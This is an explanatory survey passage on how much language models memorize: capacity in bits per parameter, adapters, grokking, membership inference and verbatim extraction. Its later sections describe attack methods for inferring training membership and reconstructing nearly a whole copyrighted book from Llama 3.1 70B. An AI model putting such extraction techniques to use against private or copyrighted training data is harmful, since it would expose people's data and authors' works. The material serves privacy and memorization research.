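In a further experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which shrinks the table and leaves the rest of the network to hold more. When all parameters are counted, their results come to about 2.2 bits per parameter at one extreme and 1.8 at the other. They suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates, because the width a model needs grows so slowly with the number of facts. Their own count of all parameters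 gives weaker support for this, because it is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits.

Researchers also differ in what they count as a stored bit. Basareh and colleagues count a fact as stored when the model's most likely answer is correct. Suppose there are 1,024 possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 1/4 and each of the others less. Their test counts all 10 bits as stored, even though the model would give the right answer only a quarter of the time if sampled. The code-length formula gives only 8 bits. The Allen-Zhu and Li test also gives partial credit, which *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) mentions as an advantage when applying the test to models that run the same layers several times. Some choices hardly change the result. For example, *memcap-results*, a small public reproduction of the random-token experiment, counts 63 tokens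 per sequence instead of 64, which gives 693 bits instead of 704.

The network's design has a moderate effect on capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that after 100 exposures to each fact, models in the style of LLaMA and Mistral, two open-weight families, stored 1.3 times less than GPT-2. They traced the difference to a variant of the MLP layer. After 1,000 exposures, the difference had nearly disappeared. Even models with no MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter.

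### Adapters

Developers often adapt a finished model by freezing its parameters and training a small set of additional ones. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, the smallest LoRA adapter has rank 1 and 2,000 parameters: a column and a row of 1,000 numbers each, which are multiplied to give a correction for each of the million entries. An adapter of rank 16 has sixteen such pairs and 32,000 parameters. People exchange adapters as separate files, so an adapter's capacity limits how much of a private training dataset someone could recover from the file.

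On the 2.2-million-parameter model, Tan and colleagues measured 2.39 bits per adapter parameter at rank 1, 2.99 at rank 3 and 3.40 at rank 16, compared with 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained the whole model. Adapters on MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters of nearly the same size on attention layers stored 2.03.

An adapter's capacity depends partly on numbers outside it. When Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a network with random frozen parameters, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The network's output layer was so weak that no token could get a probability above about 2%, which limited how many bits the adapter could save. When they let training adjust one more number, which multiplied all the outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. This was slightly more than it stored on the model trained on Wikipedia, which suggests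 that an adapter doesn't need a trained model's knowledge to build on.

*Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026), from Engram, a company that customizes models for individual users, reports the opposite trend, with LoRA adapters storing less per parameter as their rank goes up. This does not happen when the researchers train all of a model's parameters. Some decline is mathematically expected, because different pairs of rows and columns can produce the same correction. For a square matrix with *d* rows, a rank-*r* adapter has 2*dr* parameters, but only 2*dr* − *r*² of them are independent. With *d* = 1,000 and *r* = 500, a quarter of the parameters are redundant. In the adapters Tan and colleagues tested, the redundant share was about 4% at most, too little to hide the rise they saw. The two results may therefore apply to different ranges of rank, but nobody has yet settled this.

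Engram's researchers also use capacity to predict whether a dataset will fit in an adapter. They compute the dataset's code length under the frozen model, which is the number of bits the adapter would have to supply, and then choose a rank with enough capacity. As a made-up example, if a company's documents need 2 million bits under the base model and adapters hold 2 bits per parameter, the adapter needs about a million parameters. The same calculation would apply to any other dataset with the same code length. In one of Engram's examples, a rank-6 adapter stored 6.67 of a dataset's 6.75 kilobytes.

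An adapter can also leave nearly all its capacity unused. Tan and colleagues trained one with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, using ordinary supervised training. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held more than 4 million bits, but it stored about 193 bits specific to those problems, judging by a comparison with adapters trained on other additions.

### One constant or several

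A true constant of this kind exists for a much simpler device, the perceptron, which is a single artificial neuron that weighs its inputs and answers yes or no. In 1965 Thomas Cover proved that a large perceptron can learn about two random yes-or-no answers for each of its weights, and in 1988 Elizabeth Gardner derived the same limit of 2 bits per weight using methods from physics. The limit assumes the best possible weights, which a training procedure may not find. Morris and colleagues mention this result as a forerunner of their work.

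Nobody has derived the figures of 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter for transformers. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer needs only about √*N* parameters to store *N* facts, far fewer than trained models use. Each parameter would then have to hold more bits as *N* increases, without limit, and would need more digits to do so. Trained models store much less per parameter, so their figures depend on the training procedure as well as on the network.

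| Measurement | What the models learned | Parameters trained | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 100,000 to 20 million | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA on all layers | Random tokens | 12,000 to 197,000 | 2.39 to 3.40 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in English sentences | Up to several hundred million | 2 (1,000 exposures), 1 (100 exposures) |
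| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Bare facts | Up to about 321,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 5,550 to 20,658 | 0.785 |

When researchers fix the training material, the network's design, the training procedure and the way of counting, capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. For example, the capacities of Song and Ye's six model sizes lie almost exactly on a straight line. Changing any of those conditions can change the line's slope, which is the number of bits per parameter. The whole models in the table all hold between roughly 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter, so "a few bits at most" is a fair summary for well-trained small transformers. The figure of 3.6 holds for GPT-2-style models trained for a very long time on random tokens.

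### From small models to large ones

Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

The file itself takes up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Spread evenly over the 15 trillion tokens of training text, the capacity of 28.8 billion bits comes to about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. With Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the capacity would be 2 gigabytes, and with Song and Ye's, about 0.8 gigabytes. On any of these estimates, the model could not have stored more than a very small part of its training text word for word. The capacity need not be spread evenly, though, and 28.8 billion bits would be enough to store 41 million of the random sequences completely.

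The calculation extrapolates to a model with 8 billion parameters, 400 times as large as the largest one that Morris and colleagues filled with random tokens, and they caution that their results may not carry over to other conditions. Checking the figure directly would mean showing the model each of 41 million sequences 20,000 times, as in the small experiments. That would take about 52 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the model was actually trained on. Ordinary training also repeats most passages far less often, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, going from 1,000 exposures to 100 halved the capacity. So 3.6 gigabytes is an estimate of what such a model could hold if someone trained it only to memorize, not of what it stored during its real training.

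Allen-Zhu and Li also extrapolate, predicting that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, by their estimate more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* instead uses the amount of knowledge a model stores to estimate how many parameters it has. If tests showed that a model of undisclosed size stored a trillion bits of facts, the paper's range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter would put its size at 250 to 500 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 1 bit per parameter, for facts that a model has been trained on only 100 times, would put it at a trillion.

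## What a capacity limit predicts about a model

A model's capacity in bits is useful for prediction when compared with the number of bits in its training data. If the data exceed the capacity, the model can't have memorized all of them, and any remaining success must come from something other than memory. Researchers have used this comparison to predict how well a model will handle text it has never seen, and how easily an outsider can find out which texts it was trained on.

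### More data, worse predictions

A model trained on random sequences can only memorize them. To see what happens when a model can also learn general patterns, Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. FineWeb's makers had already removed duplicate documents, but cutting the documents to 64 tokens created duplicates among 1 to 2% of the passages, so Morris and colleagues removed those too. They then trained models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes and measured each model's test loss, which is its loss on passages outside its training data.

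Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. For example, a model with 5 million parameters can hold about 18 million bits. If an average passage takes 200 bits to encode (an invented figure), 90,000 passages will fill the model. In the experiment, the loss began to fall at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the model.

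A similar curve appears when researchers vary the size of the model instead of the dataset. The error on new data falls as the model grows, rises around the size at which the model can just barely fit its training data, then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. Because Morris and colleagues measure both the dataset and the model's capacity in bits, they can place the start of the second descent at the point where the two are equal.

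They offer one theory of why. As long as a model has room, training can lower the loss by storing each passage separately. When the model is full, the loss can fall further only if passages share storage, so that the model holds what they have in common once instead of many times. Suppose the dataset in the example grows to 200,000 passages, or 40 million bits, which is more than twice the capacity. If 120 of the 200 bits in each passage follow from shared patterns, and the patterns themselves take 2 million bits to store, the total comes to

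200,000 × 80 + 2 million = 18 million bits

and everything fits. The 2 million bits of patterns also help to predict passages that the model has never seen, so the test loss falls.

This explanation fits the timing, but the experiment doesn't show what changed inside the models at the turning point. It is also unclear why models would learn the shared patterns only once they are full, since learning them earlier would save storage too.

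Unintended memorization changed roughly as the theory suggests. On random data, the total rose to a plateau. On web text, measured against a stronger reference model, it rose and then fell. Some of that fall comes from the formula. A passage counts as zero whenever the reference model predicts it better, and a small model trained on a lot of text will predict most passages worse than a stronger model does.

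Commercial models are far from the turning point. At 200 bits per 64 tokens, the 15 trillion training tokens of the 8-billion-parameter model discussed earlier contain about 47 trillion bits, or about 1,600 times the model's estimated capacity. The limit therefore implies that memorizing passages one by one can account for very little of such a model's success on its training text. This is correct, but the model's ability to answer new questions already gave good reason to believe it.

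### Models that generalize with room to spare

Morris and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 paper that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. In the abstract of the later version, *How much can language models memorize?*, they dropped the word and wrote only that unintended memorization decreases at that point as models begin to generalize. The change avoids confusion, because grokking usually refers to a delay during training, in which a model gets nearly all its training examples right but gets unseen ones right only after much more training on the same examples. Alethea Power and colleagues described this delay in 2022 in small networks learning tasks such as modular arithmetic.

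Song and Ye used the same kind of task to test whether capacity determines when grokking happens. Modular arithmetic works like a clock. With the prime *p* = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 × 2 = 10 counts as 3, which means 3 ÷ 5 is 2. For any prime *p* there are *p*(*p* − 1) division problems. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on a random half of the problems and tested them on the other half. A model can memorize the answers to the training half, but it needs something like the rule to solve the test half.

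For *p* = 113, there are 12,656 problems, of which 6,328 go into training. The vocabulary has 115 tokens (113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign), so a model that treated the answers as random would need log2(115), or about 6.85 bits, for each. The total is

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits

Memorizing the answers takes about 55,200 parameters at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for these models. If capacity alone determined the outcome, a smaller model would have to find the rule or fail, while a larger one could memorize first and would therefore grok.

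The smallest successful models roughly fit this prediction. For several primes, including 113, models slightly below the threshold learned both halves almost perfectly, so they had found a more compact solution than a list of answers. But models some way above the threshold had room for the list and could still generalize without delay. At about 137,600 parameters, all ten training runs for *p* = 113 got the training half right before the test half. Models of that size can store around 108,000 bits, two and a half times what the list requires.

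Song and Ye's explanation is that memorizing and generalizing take different amounts of time, and the faster process decides what the model does first. They measured both in epochs, or complete passes through the training data:

- The memorization time is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on random labels that carry as many bits as the division answers. There is no rule behind random labels, so the model can only memorize them.
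- The generalization time is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half of the division problems.

Three regimes appear as models get larger. The smallest models underfit, learning neither half of the problems within the training limit, usually 5,000 epochs. Somewhat larger models generalize faster than they memorize, and they solve the unseen problems as soon as the training ones. Even larger models can memorize faster than they can generalize, and they grok.

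From ten primes between 97 and 139, Song and Ye fitted a law for each time:

memorization time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5*f*)

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10^8 × *p*^(−0.452) × *P*^(−1.11)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *f* is the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. In this account, capacity helps determine how fast a model memorizes. When Song and Ye plotted memorization time against *f*, the results for different primes and model sizes fell roughly on one curve.

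For *p* = 113 and 137,600 parameters, the labels fill 40% of the capacity, and the laws predict that memorization takes about 1,500 epochs and generalization about 190. With 240,000 parameters, the labels fill 23%, and the laws predict about 100 epochs for each. The laws therefore predict that consistent grokking begins at around 240,000 parameters, but it already occurred in the runs with 137,600.

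For these ten primes, the error is systematic. Even when Song and Ye used the measured times instead of the fitted laws, consistent grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than the crossing point, the size at which the two times were equal. (In a smaller test on larger primes, it sometimes began above the crossing point, as at 149 and 167.) The crossing point still ranked the ten primes nearly perfectly by the model size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988, and it improved on a prediction from the capacity threshold alone. A single correction factor wouldn't fix the parameter counts, because the gap was about 60% for modular addition and 78% for division with very weak weight decay.

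Song and Ye measured accuracy on the training data with dropout active, which lowers the score. Switching dropout off would have cut the memorization times by a factor of two to fourteen and moved the crossing point towards smaller models. Their threshold for grokking is also lenient. They count a model size as grokking consistently if all ten runs show any delay, and for *p* = 113 at 137,600 parameters the shortest delay was two epochs.

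### A prime beyond which nothing should grok consistently

The two laws also predict that memorization is faster than generalization only within a limited range of model sizes. As a model grows, its memorization time falls steeply but levels off at about 3 epochs, while its generalization time keeps falling. A larger prime means more answers to memorize, which narrows the range, and at some prime the range should disappear.

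To find that prime, set the two times equal and write *x* for 15.5*f*. After taking logarithms, the equation becomes

*x* − 1.11 ln *x* = *R*(*p*)

where *R*(*p*) depends only on the prime and fixed constants, and gets smaller as *p* rises. The left side is never less than about 0.99, its value at *x* = 1.11. Once *R*(*p*) drops below that, no model size solves the equation. This happens at *p* ≈ 168, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193.

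Song and Ye fitted the laws only on primes up to 139, so they could test the prediction on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. For 197, they tried sizes from 110,000 to 10 million parameters. Extending the trend from the smaller primes would put the start of grokking at about 810,000 parameters, well inside that range, so the absence of a consistent delay is informative.

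Song and Ye also brought grokking back at 197 by training on a smaller share of the problems, which leaves fewer answers to memorize. Grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the problems in the training set and at about 110,000 with 25%, although these experiments used five runs per size instead of ten. This is better evidence for the theory than the absence of grokking alone, because they changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect.

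The boundary is blurred. Five of the model sizes they tried at the primes 173, 181 and 191 still grokked in every run. At 199, one size would have passed the test if they had stopped at five runs. When they measured the two times directly for six primes from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed, although the fitted laws predicted no crossing.

The figure of 168 also depends heavily on which measurements go into the fit. Song and Ye report a second fit of memorization time, about 12.07 × e^(11.1*f*), which uses all the sizes for which they had results. With those constants, the same equation gives a critical prime of about 117, yet models grokked consistently at 127 and 139. The laws describe the broad trend correctly but are too imprecise to give an exact limit.

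Song and Ye's results show that a model can generalize before it is full. They don't refute the double descent that Morris and colleagues found, because Song and Ye's models learned a task with an exact rule, under strong weight decay and dropout, and web text has no single rule to find. A model that can't hold its training data has to find patterns or do badly. A model with room to spare may memorize or generalize first, and capacity alone doesn't determine which.

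### Telling which texts a model has seen

Membership inference is the attempt to judge from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It can matter even when nobody can make the model recite the text. For instance, if a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients' files, learning that someone's file was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest method is to choose a cut-off for the loss and classify every text with a lower loss as a training text. Morris and colleagues scored this test by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really were in the training data) with recall (the share of training texts that the test flags):

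F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With equal numbers of training texts and other texts, tossing a coin scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. (Flagging every text scores 0.67, so a score slightly above 0.5 is not much of an achievement.)

Capacity limits the signal available to the test. At 3.6 bits per parameter and 100 training tokens per parameter, a model has room for 0.036 bits per token, or about 2.3 bits for a 64-token passage. Passages differ in encoded length by much more than that. If one takes 150 bits to encode and another 250, a cut-off can't show which of those encodings is 2 bits shorter because of training. With 0.8 training tokens per parameter, the model has room for almost 300 bits per passage, enough to store most passages whole, so the training texts stand out.

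Morris and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to their results on web text:

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (*r* − 33.14))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

In this formula *r* has to be the size of the dataset divided by the model's capacity. The 2025 paper prints the ratio the other way up, which must be a slip, because F1 would then approach 1 for an infinitely large dataset and 0.5 for a tiny one, the reverse of what the paper describes. With the dataset on top, F1 falls from 1.006 to 0.5 as the dataset grows. (The starting value is slightly higher than F1 can be, since the curve is only an approximation.)

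To test the law on larger models, they used it to calculate which dataset sizes should produce scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 for GPT-2-style models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained models on datasets of those sizes and measured the scores. The first two columns of the table convert the dataset sizes, using 64 tokens per passage and 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Training tokens per parameter | Room per passage | Predicted F1 | Observed, 125 million | Observed, 1.5 billion |
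|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| 3.2 | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 7.0 | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

Only two of the six predictions are within 1.5 points of the true score, on a scale of 100, although the paper says they are generally that close. The largest error is more than 9 points, for the smaller model at a predicted 0.75, where the curve is steepest and, according to the paper, the law is least accurate. Both models score above the prediction in the top row of the table and below it in the other two, so the real decline is sharper than the fitted one. Still, the law gets the overall shape right for a model many times larger than the ones Morris and colleagues filled with random tokens.

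They conclude that, for an average text, the loss test will do no better than chance on any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current models are. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example had about 1,900. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments stop at 7 tokens per parameter, but the scores are already close to 0.5 at that point and there is little reason to expect them to rise again.

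### A better test, and what the ratio leaves out

The loss test is weak because some texts are easy to predict whether or not a model has seen them, so its failure doesn't mean that training texts leave no trace. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues corrected for this with an attack called LiRA. For each model they attacked, they trained 128 additional models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that about half of these models had seen any given text. They then checked whether the attacked model's loss on the text looked more like the losses of models that had seen it or of models that hadn't. The method is closely related to counterfactual memorization and takes a similarly large amount of computation.

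Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the sigmoid law predicts that the loss test will score 0.50, which is chance. LiRA scored between 0.547 and 0.699 on a different scale, the AUC, which is the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random text from outside the training data. Chance is also 0.5 on this scale, so the attack worked, though not well. Hayes and colleagues also warn against relying on reports of much higher scores, around 0.8, from attacks that need less compute. Many of those studies compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so the attacks may only have detected the difference in date.

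The ratio of data to capacity predicted only some of the results in the same experiments. When Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset at 8.3 million texts and made the models larger, the attack got better, as a capacity limit would suggest. When they increased the data in proportion to the parameters, the scores should have been about the same for every size, and Hayes and colleagues expected this too. But the model with 85 million parameters scored 0.699, the one with 489 million 0.547 and the one with 604 million 0.654. They suggest that small differences between training runs may be partly responsible.

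Repetition also matters. Over ten passes through the same dataset, the score for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. In another experiment, models of that size made a single pass over datasets of different sizes. The attack worked best at about a million texts and less well on smaller datasets, even though the sigmoid law predicts that membership is easiest to detect there. This may be because a single pass over a small dataset gives a model few updates.

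Averages also hide large differences between texts. The attack tended to work better on texts that came late in training and on longer ones. For many other texts, the result could change with the random seed. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were.

A confident, correct membership prediction did not mean that the model could recite the text. Extracting the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50 tokens from the first 50. Morris and colleagues also found cases in which the loss test scored 0.97 but extraction never succeeded.

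The ratio of data to capacity predicts average loss and, less reliably, how easily training texts can be detected. It can't predict the answer to a particular prompt, even for models as simple as Song and Ye's. Addition and multiplication modulo 113 each have 12,769 problems and the same 113 possible answers. Two models of the same size, one trained on half the addition problems and the other on half the multiplication problems, would have the same capacity and the same number of bits to learn, but given 3 and 5, the first should answer 8 and the second 15.

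## Why a total does not show which texts are stored

A model's capacity limits how much text it can store, but not which text. To find out whether a model has stored a particular passage, researchers usually try to get the model to output it, which is called extraction. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough web text, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Yet Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

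### How extraction works

The usual test splits a 100-token passage from the training data in half. The first 50 tokens, called the prefix, become the prompt. The model continues by greedy decoding, and the test succeeds if its next 50 tokens exactly match the second half, called the suffix.

Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so it can miss a true suffix that the model considers very likely if a version that differs by a comma is even more likely. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures the probability of the suffix when the system draws tokens at random from the model's predictions. Researchers can calculate this probability, like a code length, from a single run of the model on the whole passage, without drawing any samples. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the suffix has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and would appear about once in 200 attempts.

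Near-verbatim extraction also counts text that differs slightly from the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allows up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. One example is from *The Great Gatsby*, which is in the training data of Llama 1 13B. The model's greedy continuation ends in an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it fails the usual test. But that continuation has a probability of 14.8% and the exact text 14.3%, and all the versions within five edits have a total probability of at least 71.6%.

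There are too many versions to add up easily. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing at most two of the suffix's 50 tokens already gives more than a trillion. Sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps only the most probable ones (here, 20) at each step. They then add the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the suffix. The sum can't be too high, but it can be too low because the search may drop a continuation that would have counted.

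They applied all four versions of the test to passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the published training data of OLMo 2 32B. For the probabilistic versions, a passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

| Accepted continuations | Greedy decoding | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The strictest test thus finds less than a quarter of what the most lenient one does, although rates for unseen articles stay near zero throughout. In *The Great Gatsby*, allowing edits added 1,606 passages to the count for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of these, the exact text could not appear, because Cooper and colleagues let the model choose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and the book's next token was not always among them. The generated text can differ from the book by as little as a space after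 a dash.

### Two hundred books

All the rates in the table are averages over a sample, and individual works can differ widely from the average. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025, presented at the language-modelling conference COLM in 2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers, including Meta, used for training. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample doesn't represent the whole collection.

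They tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters in each book, which makes about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. The minimum probability for counting a suffix as extracted was again 0.1%, a code length of about 10 bits for the whole suffix, or 0.2 bits per token.

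Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% on random passages from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. But its coverage was effectively complete for George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% for the first *Harry Potter* book. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, at stricter minimum probabilities.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
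|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Low coverage doesn't prove that a model lacks the text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* by Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes but nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

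High coverage also doesn't mean that someone could obtain the book, since the tester has to supply the real text before every suffix. To see whether Llama 3.1 70B could continue without that help, Cooper and colleagues gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first *Harry Potter* book. They generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search, using up to 3,000 tokens of the preceding text as the prompt, which after a few steps was almost entirely the model's own output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally left out a one-line paragraph. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

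### How an average can hide a whole book

Morris and colleagues used shorter passages, with 32-token prefixes and suffixes. When the training set was very small, they could extract every passage in it. As they added data, the extraction rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for 10,000 passages outside the training data. They concluded that, in a large dataset without duplicates, all successful extraction is due to generalization.

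Equal averages can't establish that about every passage, and the appendix to Morris and colleagues' paper has a counterexample. They trained a 20-million-parameter model on more text than it could store, then looked at which passages it had memorized most. One was a string of Japanese words, which the model could reproduce in full from a single token. It was one passage in 260,000, so it could change the extraction rate by only 0.0004 percentage points. (Captions in the paper give the number of passages as 65,536, which is too few to fill a model of this size.) Seventeen of the twenty most memorized passages contained text in languages other than English. The researchers had removed all duplicates, so repetition can't explain why these passages were memorized most. They found that passages with rarer words were generally memorized more.

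Repetition in ordinary training data makes memory even more uneven. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to store, however often it occurs. Storing it shortens the code for the training data by 200 bits if the passage occurs once, and by 100,000 bits if it occurs 500 times. Storing the repeated passage therefore lowers the total loss much more, so a model with limited room is likely to store it first.

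Experiments support this. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text with extra passages inserted up to 256 times. The researchers assigned the number of copies at random to separate the effect of repetition from how easy a passage was to learn. Memorization depended on how frequent a passage was relative to the size of the training data. Models memorized a password more strongly when it appeared once among 100 billion tokens than when it appeared once among 500 billion. They could also forget a passage that appeared only early in training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorization rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize passages with few copies.

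An average reveals little about a particular text. In an invented example, a dataset contains a million different passages, each of which takes 200 bits to encode with a reference model. A short story makes up 100 of these passages. Two models each hold 20,000 bits of unintended memorization (information about particular training texts beyond general knowledge). Model A's bits are spread evenly over the dataset, while Model B's all store the story.

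| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits stored for each passage of the story | 0.02 | 200 |
| Bits stored for each other passage | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Average per passage | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two models have the same totals and averages, but only Model B can recite the story. About 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 random passages would include nothing from the story and so would show no difference between the models.

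So Morris and colleagues' average is compatible with the results for *Harry Potter*. Popular books have many copies and are often quoted. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced passages of the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that one of the tested books quotes. Presumably it learned them from other sources.

A model with less capacity per token of training data can even store more of a particular book. Meta trained Llama 1 65B on about 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion, so the newer model has about a tenth as much capacity per token. Yet its coverage of *Harry Potter*, at a minimum probability of 1%, is 91%, compared with 25% for the older model. The book may have occurred more often in the newer training data, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

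The averages do not always become equal in large models. On 50-token suffixes from Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues found a greedy extraction rate of 0.74% for OLMo 2 32B's training text and about 0.04% for comparable unseen text. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites may account for some of the difference.

### Whether output proves storage

Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text is not enough to show that a model has memorized it, because the right prompt can make a model output almost anything. If someone asks for the word "cat" a thousand times, the model may produce a long, perfectly predictable text that was not in its training data. Similarly, a model may give the value of 2^100 by calculating it rather than recalling it.

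*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists examples closer to ordinary web text. Given a few dates in December with their days of the week, a model continues the calendar correctly. It also completes an alphabetical index and a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. The model needs only a rule to continue the calendar, but the presidents' dates don't follow from any rule, so it must have stored them. It could have learned them from other texts, though.

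*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with 1,000 passages that a one-billion-parameter model could complete word for word. The researchers removed every exact copy of these passages from the data for a new training run. Many of the passages the original model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many versions that differ only in a name or a year. Removing exact copies leaves the other versions in place. Cooper and colleagues object to this whole line of work on the grounds that a model trained on a near-duplicate has, for practical purposes, been trained on the text.

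They agree, however, that a match proves nothing by itself. When they asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages in the prompt, it succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of unseen ones. Short matches are also weak evidence. For suffixes of ten tokens, the extraction rate was 7.54% on training text, but unseen text would produce a rate of about 1.84%, a quarter as much. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes another study, which claimed that further training lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. According to Cooper, that study counted matches that were too short, used prompts that may have given away some of the text, and made no comparison with unseen text.

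The evidence that a model has stored a text is that it gives a very high probability to long, distinctive passages from it. To check that such probabilities don't arise by chance, Cooper and colleagues' book study tested Llama 3.1 on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training data ends. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages had a probability as high as 10^−15, which is a trillion times lower than the study's minimum for extraction. Knowing English or how novels usually go is evidently far from enough to reproduce 50 exact tokens of a new novel.

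In their later work, Cooper and colleagues used unseen books to set the threshold itself. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they took another Dan Brown novel, published in 2025, and removed its quotations from older sources. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage was 10^−21, rounded up. Passages above that threshold cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, so the model has retained something specific about most of the book. But producing a passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Only 12.3% of the book could be produced within 100,000 attempts, and Cooper and colleagues propose to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that can realistically be extracted.

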